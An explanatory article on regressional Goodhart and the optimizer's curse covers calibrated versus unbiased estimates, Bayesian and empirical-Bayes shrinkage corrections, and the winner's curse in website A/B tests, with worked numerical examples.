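# Regressional Goodhart: why the option with the highest estimate disappoints, and whether calibration prevents it

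## Why the highest estimate tends to be too high, and what calibration means

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that appears when someone chooses among options using imperfect estimates of their value. The option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimating method is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is much too high, and usually both play a part. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Economists call it the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it.

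An option's true value, v, is what it is really worth, and its estimate, x, is the figure that the chooser's analysis produced. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, describe the true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In their example, the estimate comes from a $50,000 consulting study, while calculating the true value might cost millions. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces the passage. The disappointment is x − v for the chosen option. In any one decision it may well be negative, meaning that the option is worth more than estimated. The disappointment is predictable when its average over many decisions is above zero.

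### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply the remark to almost any measure that stops working once somebody steers by it, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, allow that the term may have become ambiguous in the process. Their paper expands a division into four forms that Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed in 2017:

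- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary cases.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that does not carry through to the goal, like the person in Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018) who carries an umbrella around to make it rain.
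- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, manipulate the measure.

Garrabrant models the regressional form as a measure that equals the goal plus noise, or x = v + error. Options with a large x usually have a large v, but they usually have a large error too, so v is predictably smaller than x. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so these players will be better than randomly chosen ones, but their ability will be less exceptional than their height.

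It takes very little to produce the effect, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes makes clear. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that for options of a given true value they average to that value. Compare the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the one that is truly best:

x(chosen) − v(chosen) ≥ x(chosen) − v(best) ≥ x(best) − v(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero because the errors are unbiased. So the disappointment, on the far left, averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if errors sometimes lift another option's estimate above that of the truly best one.

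Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at extreme values. This is true of the gap between the goal and the raw measure, but a chooser who knows about the gap might adjust for it, and then the disappointment need not be predictable.

### Regression to the mean

Statisticians knew the pattern long before anyone named it after Goodhart. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Francis Galton (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. The children's heights deviated from the typical height by, on average, two-thirds as much as their parents' did. Galton attributed this to children inheriting partly from more distant ancestors, whose more ordinary heights diluted the parents' contribution.

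Yet the same data also showed him that the parents of an unusually tall man deviate from average height only a third as much as he does. Ancestry can hardly explain why parents should be closer to average than their children. Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, treats the effect as statistical rather than genetic. When two measurements are imperfectly correlated, cases chosen for being extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other.

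Senn illustrates this by simulating two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 people, with no treatment in between. The population as a whole does not change. But the 285 people whose first reading was high enough to count as hypertensive average more than 2 mmHg lower on the second. A clinic that calls back only those 285 will see an improvement, because it misses the people whose readings went from normal to high. Choosing the highest estimate on a list is equivalent to calling back only the people with high readings.

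### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

Galton's two fractions, two-thirds and one-third, came from the same families. They differ because he fixed the parents' height and averaged over children in one case, and fixed the child's height and averaged over parents in the other. Estimates and true values also have two such averages, and each gives a different sense in which estimates can be right:

- Unbiased: for options of a given true value, the estimates average to that value. In symbols, E[x | v] = v.
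- Calibrated: for options with a given estimate, the true values average to that estimate. In symbols, E[v | x] = x.

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, start with the familiar example of weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on a proportion p of the days for which they gave a probability p of rain. Calibration concerns the average of v for a given x, which is the relevant average for someone choosing between options, because they can see the estimate x but not the true value v. Stigler (1990), in *A Galtonian Perspective on Shrinkage Estimators*, made this point in Galton's terms, writing that the ordinary unbiased estimate rests on the "wrong" regression line.

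A small example shows the difference between the two. Each option is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and its estimate is either 5 too high or 5 too low, also with equal chances. This gives four equally likely cases.

| True value (v) | Error | Estimate (x) | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | +5 | 15 | 10 |

The estimates are unbiased. Options worth 0 receive −5 or 5, which average to 0, and options worth 10 receive 5 or 15, which average to 10. But every option estimated at 15 is worth 10, and every option estimated at −5 is worth 0. Only the estimate of 5 equals the average true value of the options that receive it, since half are worth 0 and half are worth 10. Replacing −5, 5 and 15 with 0, 5 and 10 calibrates the estimates.

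Calibrating the estimates also makes them biased. Options worth 10 now receive 5 or 10, an average of 7.5, and options worth 0 receive an average of 2.5. Noisy estimates cannot be both calibrated and unbiased, provided the averages used below are finite. If estimates x of the true values v had both properties, the average of xv would equal the average of v² (by unbiasedness) and also the average of x² (by calibration). The average of (x − v)², which is the average of x² minus twice that of xv plus that of v², would then be zero, so the estimates would contain no error.

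Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, states that avoiding predictable disappointment requires calibration, meaning that knowing the size of an estimate should give the chooser "no way to systematically correct estimates up or down". The estimates in the example are not calibrated, because they can be corrected by lowering every 15 to 10 and raising every −5 to 0. No such rule can improve calibrated estimates. If x is a calibrated estimate and f(x) is any proposed correction, the average squared error of f(x) equals that of x plus the average of (x − f(x))², so any change increases the average squared error.

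Calibration requires more than being right on average. The uncorrected estimates in the example average 5 over all options, and so do the true values, because the overestimates at 15 cancel the underestimates at −5. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) distinguish the two conditions for forecasts of all kinds and call the stronger one auto-calibration. The difference matters when choosing, because someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate gets the overestimates and seldom the underestimates that would balance them.

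### Calibration without information

An analyst who ignores the evidence and gives every option in the example an estimate of 5 is perfectly calibrated, because the true values of options with that estimate average 5. But the estimates are useless for choosing between the options, because they are all the same.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two rain forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecasts 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first separates rainy days from dry ones. The paper distinguishes them using the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, which is exactly the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast lies from the average outcome on the days that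 received it. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, so it is lower when the forecaster sorts the days better. The perfect forecaster scores 0 on both, while the 50% forecaster scores 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement. A third forecaster, who forecasts 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones, is miscalibrated but sorts the days perfectly. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625, much better than the 50% forecaster's 0.25.

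Recalibrating changes the estimate given to each group of options, but not which options are grouped together. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing the forecast for those days to 40% removes the calibration error but leaves them in one group. Changing the estimates from −5, 5 and 15 to 0, 5 and 10 was the same kind of correction. Before it, every estimate missed by exactly 5, so the average squared error was 25. Half of that came from miscalibration, and half from options with true values of 0 and 10 sharing the estimate of 5. Recalibrating removes the first half. Giving every option an estimate of 5 also produces an average squared error of 25, but all of that error comes from failing to separate options with different true values.

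Calibration is poor evidence of skill. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. In real data, the better forecaster may also be worse calibrated. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two models that forecast the daily variance of returns on S&P futures between 2008 and 2022. The model that used price movements within each day had the better average score (1.775 against 2.522, lower being better), yet a standard test firmly rejected its calibration and did not reject the other model's. Recalibrating its forecasts would have improved its score by only 0.034, while its greater ability to tell calm days from turbulent ones improved its score by about 0.78 relative to the other model.

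### The forecast and the choice

Someone choosing among options can make two separate errors. They can expect too much of the option they choose, and they can choose the wrong one. Disappointment measures the first error. The second is usually measured by regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. In *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) attributes the curse only to the first error. In his account, the optimizer may be deciding well but is mistaken to use the winning estimates, uncorrected, to predict what the decisions will be worth.

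The 0-or-10 example confirms this. If someone chooses the higher-rated of two independent options, breaking ties at random, the averages are as follows.

| Estimates in use | Estimate of chosen option | True value of chosen option | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 5 or 15 (unbiased) | 8.75 | 6.875 | 1.875 | 0.625 |
| 0, 5 or 10 (calibrated) | 6.875 | 6.875 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 5 for every option | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

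Calibrating the estimates removes the disappointment but doesn't reduce the regret, because the calibrated estimates (0, 5 and 10) rank the options in the same order as the original ones (−5, 5 and 15). Estimating 5 for every option also removes the disappointment, but it leads to a much worse choice.

Correction can improve the choice when it changes the order of the options. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which true values follow a bell curve with variance 1 and each estimate is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with even odds. If the bell curve is centred on zero, an estimate of 9 almost certainly belongs to an option worth −1, and an estimate of −9 to an option worth 1. The uncorrected estimates rank the worse option far above the better one, and calibration reverses that order. Errors like these are unusual, but the order can also change, more commonly, when some estimates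 are noisier than others and need a larger correction.

The zero disappointment in the table's second row also depends on the two options being independent, so that the losing estimate gives no information about the winner. Calibration means that options with a given estimate have a true value equal to that estimate on average, but it does not by itself guarantee the same average among those that also beat all the other options.

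## Three projects of equal value: the size of the disappointment and the Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect in their 2006 paper, *The optimizer's curse*, with a firm choosing among three projects, each with a true value of exactly zero. The firm's analysts estimate each project separately, and their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation of an estimate is its standard error, roughly the typical size of the error.) The firm picks the project with the highest estimate.

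The highest estimate averages 0.85. The project is worth nothing, so the average disappointment is also 0.85, although none of the three estimates is too high on average. The highest estimate falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the firm expects a gain from a worthless project. Ben-Haim applies the same reasoning to any level and any number of projects. If each of n independent estimates has probability F of falling below a given level, the highest has probability Fⁿ of doing so. A single estimate exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, so the highest of three exceeds 1 about 40% of the time.

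The average disappointment scales with the standard error. If three projects are each worth $10 million and the standard error is $2 million, the winning estimate averages about $11.7 million. The disappointment also grows with the number of projects. Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten projects, and the figure for 30 comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

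| Number of equal projects | Average disappointment, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The growth slows down. Going from one project to three adds 0.85, while going from ten to thirty adds only about 0.5.

A firm seldom learns a project's true value in this sense. It sees what the project earned, which also depends on luck after the decision. Smith and Winkler treat the outcome as a random draw with mean v, so over many decisions the average gap between estimates and outcomes approaches the average disappointment.

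### Where the disappointment comes from

The proof that unbiased estimates produce an average disappointment of zero or more can also take the form of an exact sum:

x(chosen) − v(chosen) = [x(chosen) − x(best)] + [x(best) − v(best)] + [v(best) − v(chosen)]

The terms x(best) and v(best) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel out.

- x(chosen) − x(best) is the lead of the winning estimate over the estimate of the truly best project. It is never negative.
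- x(best) − v(best) is the error on the truly best project. It averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.
- v(best) − v(chosen) is the regret, which is also never negative.

The average disappointment is therefore the average lead plus the average regret. Both are zero if the firm always picks the best project. Otherwise, leaving aside exact ties, the average disappointment is positive. When all three projects are worthless, no choice can cause regret, so the average disappointment of 0.85 is equal to the average lead.

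Smith and Winkler acknowledge that equal true values are an extreme case, because even perfect estimates could not rank one project above another. They therefore also consider three projects worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard error of 1. The 2006 paper gave the wrong disappointment for every Δ above zero. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the error.

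| Spacing between true values (Δ) | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to their simulation model but give no details. The printed figures match the average lead alone to within about 0.01, which suggests that the simulation subtracted the best project's value from the winning estimate instead of the chosen project's value. At a spacing of 1.0, the firm picks the middle project about 22% of the time and loses 1, and picks the worst about 5% of the time and loses 2. The average regret is therefore 0.32, which is the difference between 0.22 and 0.54.

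In the printed figures, the curse nearly vanishes once the projects differ by two standard errors, but the corrected figures show that a firm that finds the best project 92% of the time still overestimates its choice by a fifth of a standard error on average. The old figures are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim reproduced them in his 2019 lecture notes.

### Errors that the projects share

So far the three errors have been independent, but in practice estimates often share inputs. If a company compares several ways of developing one oil field, every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is there, and a guess that is too high raises them all.

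Smith and Winkler show how the average disappointment depends on whether the errors agree, using two projects of equal value where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the winning estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so there is no disappointment on average. If they always disagree, the firm always picks the project whose estimate is too high, and the disappointment is always the full fixed amount.

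Only the part of the error that differs between projects can affect which one wins. In the example with three worthless projects, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each error's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is common to all three. The disappointment then falls from 0.85 to 0.85 × √0.5, or 0.60. The common part still makes individual forecasts wrong, sometimes badly, but it averages zero for the winner, as it does for the other projects.

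### Deriving the correction

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before choosing, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. In *The optimizer's curse*, they describe this method as "disciplined skepticism". The firm needs a prior, which is a distribution of the true values it considers plausible before seeing the analysis, and a description of how accurate the analysis is.

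Suppose that the true values of projects like these follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation t, and that the errors follow a bell curve with average zero and standard deviation s. Take a project with estimate x. The probability that its true value is v is proportional to the product of two terms, one for how common such projects are and one for how likely the analysis is to produce x when the value is v:

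exp(−(v − m)² / 2t²) × exp(−(x − v)² / 2s²)

As a function of v, this product is again a bell curve, so its average lies at its peak. At the peak, the pull of the prior equals the pull of the estimate:

(v − m) / t² = (x − v) / s²

Solving for v gives the posterior mean, the average true value of projects with this estimate:

corrected estimate = m + (x − m) / (1 + s²/t²)

The firm keeps only part of the estimate's distance from the prior mean. If errors are as large as the real differences between projects (s = t), it keeps half. If errors are twice as large, it keeps a fifth, and if they are half as large, four-fifths. This is the same shrinkage as in Galton's regression line, with the slope written in terms of the two spreads. An estimate below the prior mean m moves up by the same rule.

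The three worthless projects are the case t = 0. Their true values don't differ, so the correction moves every estimate to zero, and the firm correctly expects no value from whichever one it picks.

For a less extreme case, let the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of three draws from a bell curve averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages 0.85 × 1.41, or 1.20. The winning project's true value averages half of that, 0.60. The formula also halves the estimate, so the firm's corrected estimate for its choice also averages 0.60. The same calculation for more projects gives these figures.

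| Number of projects | Winner's original estimate | Winner's corrected estimate | Winner's true value | True value of the best project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

The firm halves the winning estimate whether it compared three projects or thirty, so it does not need to know how many there were. Comparing more projects increases the overestimation by raising the winning estimate, and halving a higher estimate takes more off it. The correction is right only on average, and in any one case the true value varies around the corrected estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

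The last column shows that the regret remains: the best of three projects is worth 0.85 on average and the chosen one 0.60.

### Why choosing among corrected estimates does not bring the curse back

An early commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces a new set of estimates. If picking the highest of the old estimates led to disappointment, picking the highest of the new ones should too.

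The worry is justified for conventional estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) notes that selection changes the distribution of these estimates, so they always need an explicit correction for it, whereas the need is "less obvious" in a Bayesian analysis. A short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows why a Bayesian chooser doesn't need one. Let I be everything the chooser knows when choosing, including all the estimates, and let the corrected estimate of each project be its expected value given I, c(i) = E[v(i) | I].

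1. The chooser picks a project, k, by looking at the corrected estimates, which depend only on I. So in all situations with the same information, the chooser picks the same project.
2. In those situations, the true value of project k averages E[v(k) | I]. By definition, this is c(k), the estimate on which the chooser relied.
3. The disappointment c(k) − v(k) therefore averages zero for each possible state of information, and so it averages zero overall.

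The proof doesn't require bell curves, independent errors or equally reliable estimates. It doesn't use the fact that c(k) is the highest corrected estimate, so a firm that chose the lowest one, or the third on the list, would also get, on average, what it expected.

The same three steps fail for estimates that are only unbiased. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the chooser does not know the true value. Another commenter on the post quotes a passage in which Smith and Winkler call the issue one of "proper conditioning".

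*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a result about the quality of the choice, which Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address. Suppose project j has the highest original estimate and project k has the highest corrected estimate. Given what the chooser knows, k's expected true value minus j's is c(k) − c(j), which cannot be negative because c(k) is the highest corrected estimate. Choosing by the corrected estimates is therefore at least as good on average as choosing by the original ones, and strictly better if the two methods sometimes pick projects with different corrected estimates.

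### What the proof requires

The expected value in the definition of c(i) must be the real average, so the prior must be correct. If a firm assumes too wide a spread of true values, it will shrink its estimates too little, and some disappointment will remain.

The chooser must also consider all the estimates together, because correcting each one separately may not be enough. Suppose the three projects are oil ventures, and half of the variance in their true values comes from the future oil price, which affects all three equally. The other half is specific to each venture. The true values still have a spread of 1, and the errors are independent with a spread of 1. Anyone who looks at only one estimate should still halve it, and the halved estimates are calibrated.

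The winner still disappoints, even though the halved estimates are right on average across all ventures. Its original estimate now averages 1.04, so its halved estimate averages 0.52, but its true value averages only 0.35. The oil price raises all three ventures equally and can't explain why one has a higher estimate than the others, so error accounts for more of the winner's lead than halving corrects for.

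The solution is to compute the expected value from all three estimates together. In this example, it is the sum of one-third of the venture's own estimate, one-third of the average of the three estimates, and one-third of the prior mean (here zero). For the winner, this averages 0.35, as it should. When all three estimates are high, the likely reason is a high oil price, and the higher average makes the correction smaller than when only one estimate is high. Smith and Winkler propose this kind of prior, called a hierarchical prior, for a chooser who is unsure of the typical value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes their approach as shrinking the estimates towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the estimates.

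The example also fits a wider finding in *The optimizer's curse* that positive correlation between true values increases the disappointment, while positive correlation between errors reduces it. The winner's original estimate is too high by an average of 0.60 when the ventures are independent and 0.69 when they share an oil price. The shared price makes the ventures' true values differ less, so error has more influence on which one wins.

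### When the choice stays the same

In every bell-curve example so far, the correction doesn't change the ranking. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the projects share one prior, the formula multiplies each estimate's distance from m by the same factor. For example, when m is 0 and errors and true values have the same spread, estimates of 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8 become 0.7, 0.15 and −0.4. The oil ventures also keep their order, because the correction gives the common average the same weight for each venture. The correction can put a different project first only when some estimates are noisier than others or the projects have different priors.

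A firm that has to pick exactly one of its three projects thus gains only a better forecast, which matters when it sets a budget or promises results to investors. If the firm can also reject all three, the forecast may decide whether it proceeds. For example, if the winning project costs 1.0 to carry out and the estimates above exclude that cost, the original estimate of 1.4 is a reason to go ahead, but the corrected estimate of 0.7 is a reason to stop.

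### Ways to do without a prior

The Bayesian correction requires a distribution of true values, which the firm may not have. Ben-Haim raises this problem and proposes that the firm start from the least value it can accept. For each project, the firm calculates how wrong the estimate could be, in units of that estimate's uncertainty, before the true value would fall below this minimum. It then picks the project with the largest margin. If the estimates are equally uncertain, this is again the project with the highest estimate. The rule does not forecast the project's value, but a firm that plans around the minimum rather than the estimate is less likely to be disappointed.

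Another solution is to estimate each project's value twice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* considers two unbiased estimates of each project with independent errors. The firm chooses the project with the highest first estimate and uses that project's second estimate as its forecast. Since the second estimates had no influence on the choice, the error in the winner's second estimate still averages zero, whatever the distribution of true values.

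The drawback is that the firm chooses with only part of its evidence. In the example with three independent projects and equal spreads, suppose the firm has two equally good estimates of each project, and their average has an error of spread 1. Choosing by the average yields a project worth 0.60 on average, while choosing by one estimate yields a project worth about 0.49. The second estimate of that project also averages 0.49, so the firm avoids the disappointment but ends up with a slightly worse project.

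The second estimate isn't calibrated either. If it is unusually high for the winner, it is probably too high, and if it is low, it is probably too low. These errors cancel over all decisions, so the average disappointment is zero. But if a firm used the second estimates to reconsider its choice, it would also be selecting on their errors, and the chosen project would again disappoint on average.

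Machine learning developers follow the same procedure when they choose between models on one set of data and measure the winner's accuracy on another. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that many let the second set influence the choice, which tends to make the measured accuracy too high. The problem also arises inside some learning algorithms. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. It updates its estimate for one action using the highest estimate among the actions available next, so even unbiased estimates turn into overestimates. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, picks the next action with one and takes its value from the other. In his experiments, it converged faster than ordinary Q-learning.

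### Forerunners and a parallel discovery

Smith and Winkler credit others with noticing the effect earlier. K. C. Brown wrote in 1974 about the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects. Smith and Winkler took their term for the gap between the outcome and the estimate from J. R. Harrison and J. G. March's 1984 article, *Decision making and postdecision surprises*. Neither work named the effect.

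Andrew Gelman arrived at a version of it independently. In his 2026 post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, he recalls a paper on decision trees that he and two colleagues published in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler's, and that had been cited only three times. He considers Smith and Winkler's paper better, mainly because it makes a stronger case that the problem is important. Their paper studies one choice among many options, while his studies many choices between two options.

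*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, a manuscript of Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), uses the example of two methods for teaching mathematics. Each method works better in some school districts than in others, and each district can adopt only one. Officials want to predict the national average test score if every district uses its better method. The obvious approach is to test both methods on a few students in each district, take the higher result, and average these results over the country.

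The prediction will be too high. The higher of two results equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them. Errors in the midpoint are as often positive as negative, so they cancel over many districts, but errors in the distance don't. If the two methods are equally good, the true distance is zero, but the measured distance is positive whichever method did better. With a standard error of one point on each result and equally good methods everywhere, the national prediction is 0.56 points too high on average, the same as for two equal projects. Adding more districts makes the prediction more precise but doesn't reduce this average error.

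Rogard and colleagues compared two corrections in simulations with 20 districts and three observations for each method in each district. The parametric bootstrap uses a fitted model to estimate how much the higher result tends to overshoot, then subtracts that amount. The hierarchical Bayesian model shrinks each result towards the average for its method, by an amount that depends on how much the districts appear to differ. Both corrections reduced the bias of the prediction, and the Bayesian model reduced it at least as much as the bootstrap did.

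Their measure of bias compares the prediction with the score that districts would achieve by adopting the truly better method, whereas Smith and Winkler's disappointment compares it with the score they would achieve by adopting the method that scores higher in the test. Suppose the two methods have independent true values, and the standard deviations of the true values and errors are both 1. The higher test result, which serves as the prediction, then averages 0.80, while the true value averages 0.56 for the better method and 0.40 for the chosen one. The prediction is too high by 0.23 on their measure, but the districts would fall short of it by 0.40.

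## Website experiments: learning the correction from past results

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of its website or app (A) or a changed version (B), then compares the two groups on a metric such as revenue per user. The measured difference, x, is an unbiased estimate of the change's true effect, v, and the company can calculate the estimate's standard error, s, from the same data. Many companies launch a change if its measured gain is statistically significant, which usually means at least 1.96 standard errors above zero.

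A firm choosing among three projects has to supply its own prior, but a large website can estimate one from the results of its thousands of tests, which show how widely the effects of changes to the site vary.

### Adding up the winners

A team that wants to report its contribution for the year may add up the measured gains of everything it launched. The total will be too high, because a change is more likely to pass the threshold when the noise is in its favour. If the noise follows a bell curve and the company launches whenever x exceeds a threshold c, each test adds this much to the overstatement on average:

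s × φ((c − v) / s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Dividing by the chance of a launch gives the average overstatement per launched change. The figures below assume a threshold of 1.96 standard errors and, except for the percentages, are in standard errors.

| True effect | Chance of launch | Average estimate if launched | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.34 | 2.34 |
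| 1 | 17% | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 1.96 | 50% | 2.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 85% | 3.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.05 | 0.05 |

A company that tests 100 worthless changes will launch two or three of them and report a total gain of 5.8 standard errors. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that this upward bias persists even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each has a finite number of users.

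A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and tests with lower power tend to exaggerate effects more. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse*, retested four popular design ideas, including rounded buttons and a "sticky" call-to-action, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Some of the ideas may work better in other conditions, but the team thinks it more likely that many of the earlier figures came from tests with power below 50%. In the table, a test with 50% power exaggerates the effect of a launched change by 41%.

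*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), an early industry study of the problem from Airbnb, estimated the bias in the total effect of launched features. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, Lee and Shen examined how adding up only the significant experiments inflates the total, and proposed estimators that remove the excess. These plug-in estimators replace the unknown quantities in a formula with measured ones.

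The simplest plug-in version of the formula above replaces v with x for every test, launched or not. On average, this subtracts too much for worthless changes (0.11 standard errors per test, when the overstatement is 0.06) and too little for changes whose true effect is exactly at the threshold (0.28, when the overstatement is 0.40). These errors partly cancel over many tests, so the corrected total can be good even if the correction for any single change is poor.

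A reader who found Airbnb's correction unconvincing wrote to Andrew Gelman, who recommended a multilevel model in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* (2018). This model treats the true effects as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution along with the effects. It gives a correction for each change as well as for the total.

Individual corrections matter when a company compares its teams. In the Amazon paper *Overcoming the winner's curse*, Ryan Kessler (2024) warns that companies often divide resources among product groups according to the estimated gains from their launches. Since noisier tests overstate gains more, a group that runs many small tests can look more productive than a group that runs a few large ones. Kessler proves that if the prior is correct, the errors in the Bayesian estimates for launched features sum to zero on average, whatever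 launch threshold each feature had to meet.

### How past estimates reveal the spread of true effects

A company can't observe the true effects of its tests, but it can work out how much they vary. The variance of the estimates across many tests is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the noise. The company can calculate the variance of the estimates from its past results and the variance of the noise from the user data within each test, then subtract the noise variance to get the variance of the true effects. If past estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and each has a standard error of 4, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(25 − 16), or 3. The bell-curve shrinkage formula then keeps 9/25, or 36%, of each estimate's distance from the average. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data.

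The shrinkage formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula drops that assumption:

corrected value = x + s² × (slope of log f at x)

Here f(x) is the density of the estimates, the smoothed histogram of past results. The derivation takes four steps and assumes only that the noise follows a bell curve.

1. Let g(v) be the unknown density of true effects. An estimate of x can come from any true effect, so f(x) is the sum (strictly, the integral) over all v of g(v) × bell(x − v), where bell is the density of the noise.
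2. The slope of bell(x − v) with respect to x is bell(x − v) × (v − x)/s². So the slope of f is the sum over all v of g(v) × bell(x − v) × (v − x)/s².
3. Dividing by f(x) turns the weights g(v) × bell(x − v) into the probabilities of each true effect given the estimate. The slope of f divided by f is therefore (E[v | x] − x)/s².
4. The slope of f divided by f is also the slope of log f. Rearranging gives E[v | x] = x + s² × (slope of log f at x).

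The formula no longer contains the unknown g, so the company can calculate the correction from its own histogram. On the right side of the histogram, where the density falls, more changes have true effects a little below x than a little above it. An estimate of x is therefore more often a lucky result from a weaker change than an unlucky result from a stronger one, and the negative slope lowers the estimate.

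The formula returns E[v | x], so its output is calibrated, and no further correction based on the estimate alone can improve it. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) credit Bradley Efron with showing in 2011 that this is the correction that removes selection bias. If the estimates follow a bell curve, log f has a slope of −(x − m)/(s² + t²), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage.

The main difficulty in practice is estimating the slope of the histogram. Winners come from the far right, where there are few past results, so the correction is least certain for the results the company most needs to correct. Tests of different sizes also have different standard errors, and the formula needs a separate histogram for each standard error.

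Another way to learn the correction is to split the users of each past test at random into two halves. The second half's result is the true effect plus fresh noise, which averages zero whatever the first half's result. Among tests with a first-half result of x, the average second-half result therefore estimates E[v | x], so regressing second-half results on first-half results gives the correction. This correction suits tests of half the size, since full tests have less noise. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) draws on both regression and empirical Bayes. In simulated and real examples, its methods reduced selection bias and improved confidence intervals compared with existing methods.

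### Shrinking large effects less

Bell-curve shrinkage keeps the same fraction of every estimate when the standard errors are equal. A genuine breakthrough therefore loses as large a share of its measured effect as a lucky dud. In November 2025, researchers at Meta proposed a "hybrid" method in *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that starts from the same learned spread but adjusts it for each experiment. The version of March 2026 gives a simple formula. If t² is the variance of true effects learned from past experiments, and the prior mean is zero, the method replaces t² with (x² + t²)/4. The fraction of the estimate that it keeps is then

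(x² + t²) / (x² + t² + 4s²)

With s and t both equal to 1, the two methods compare as follows.

| Estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
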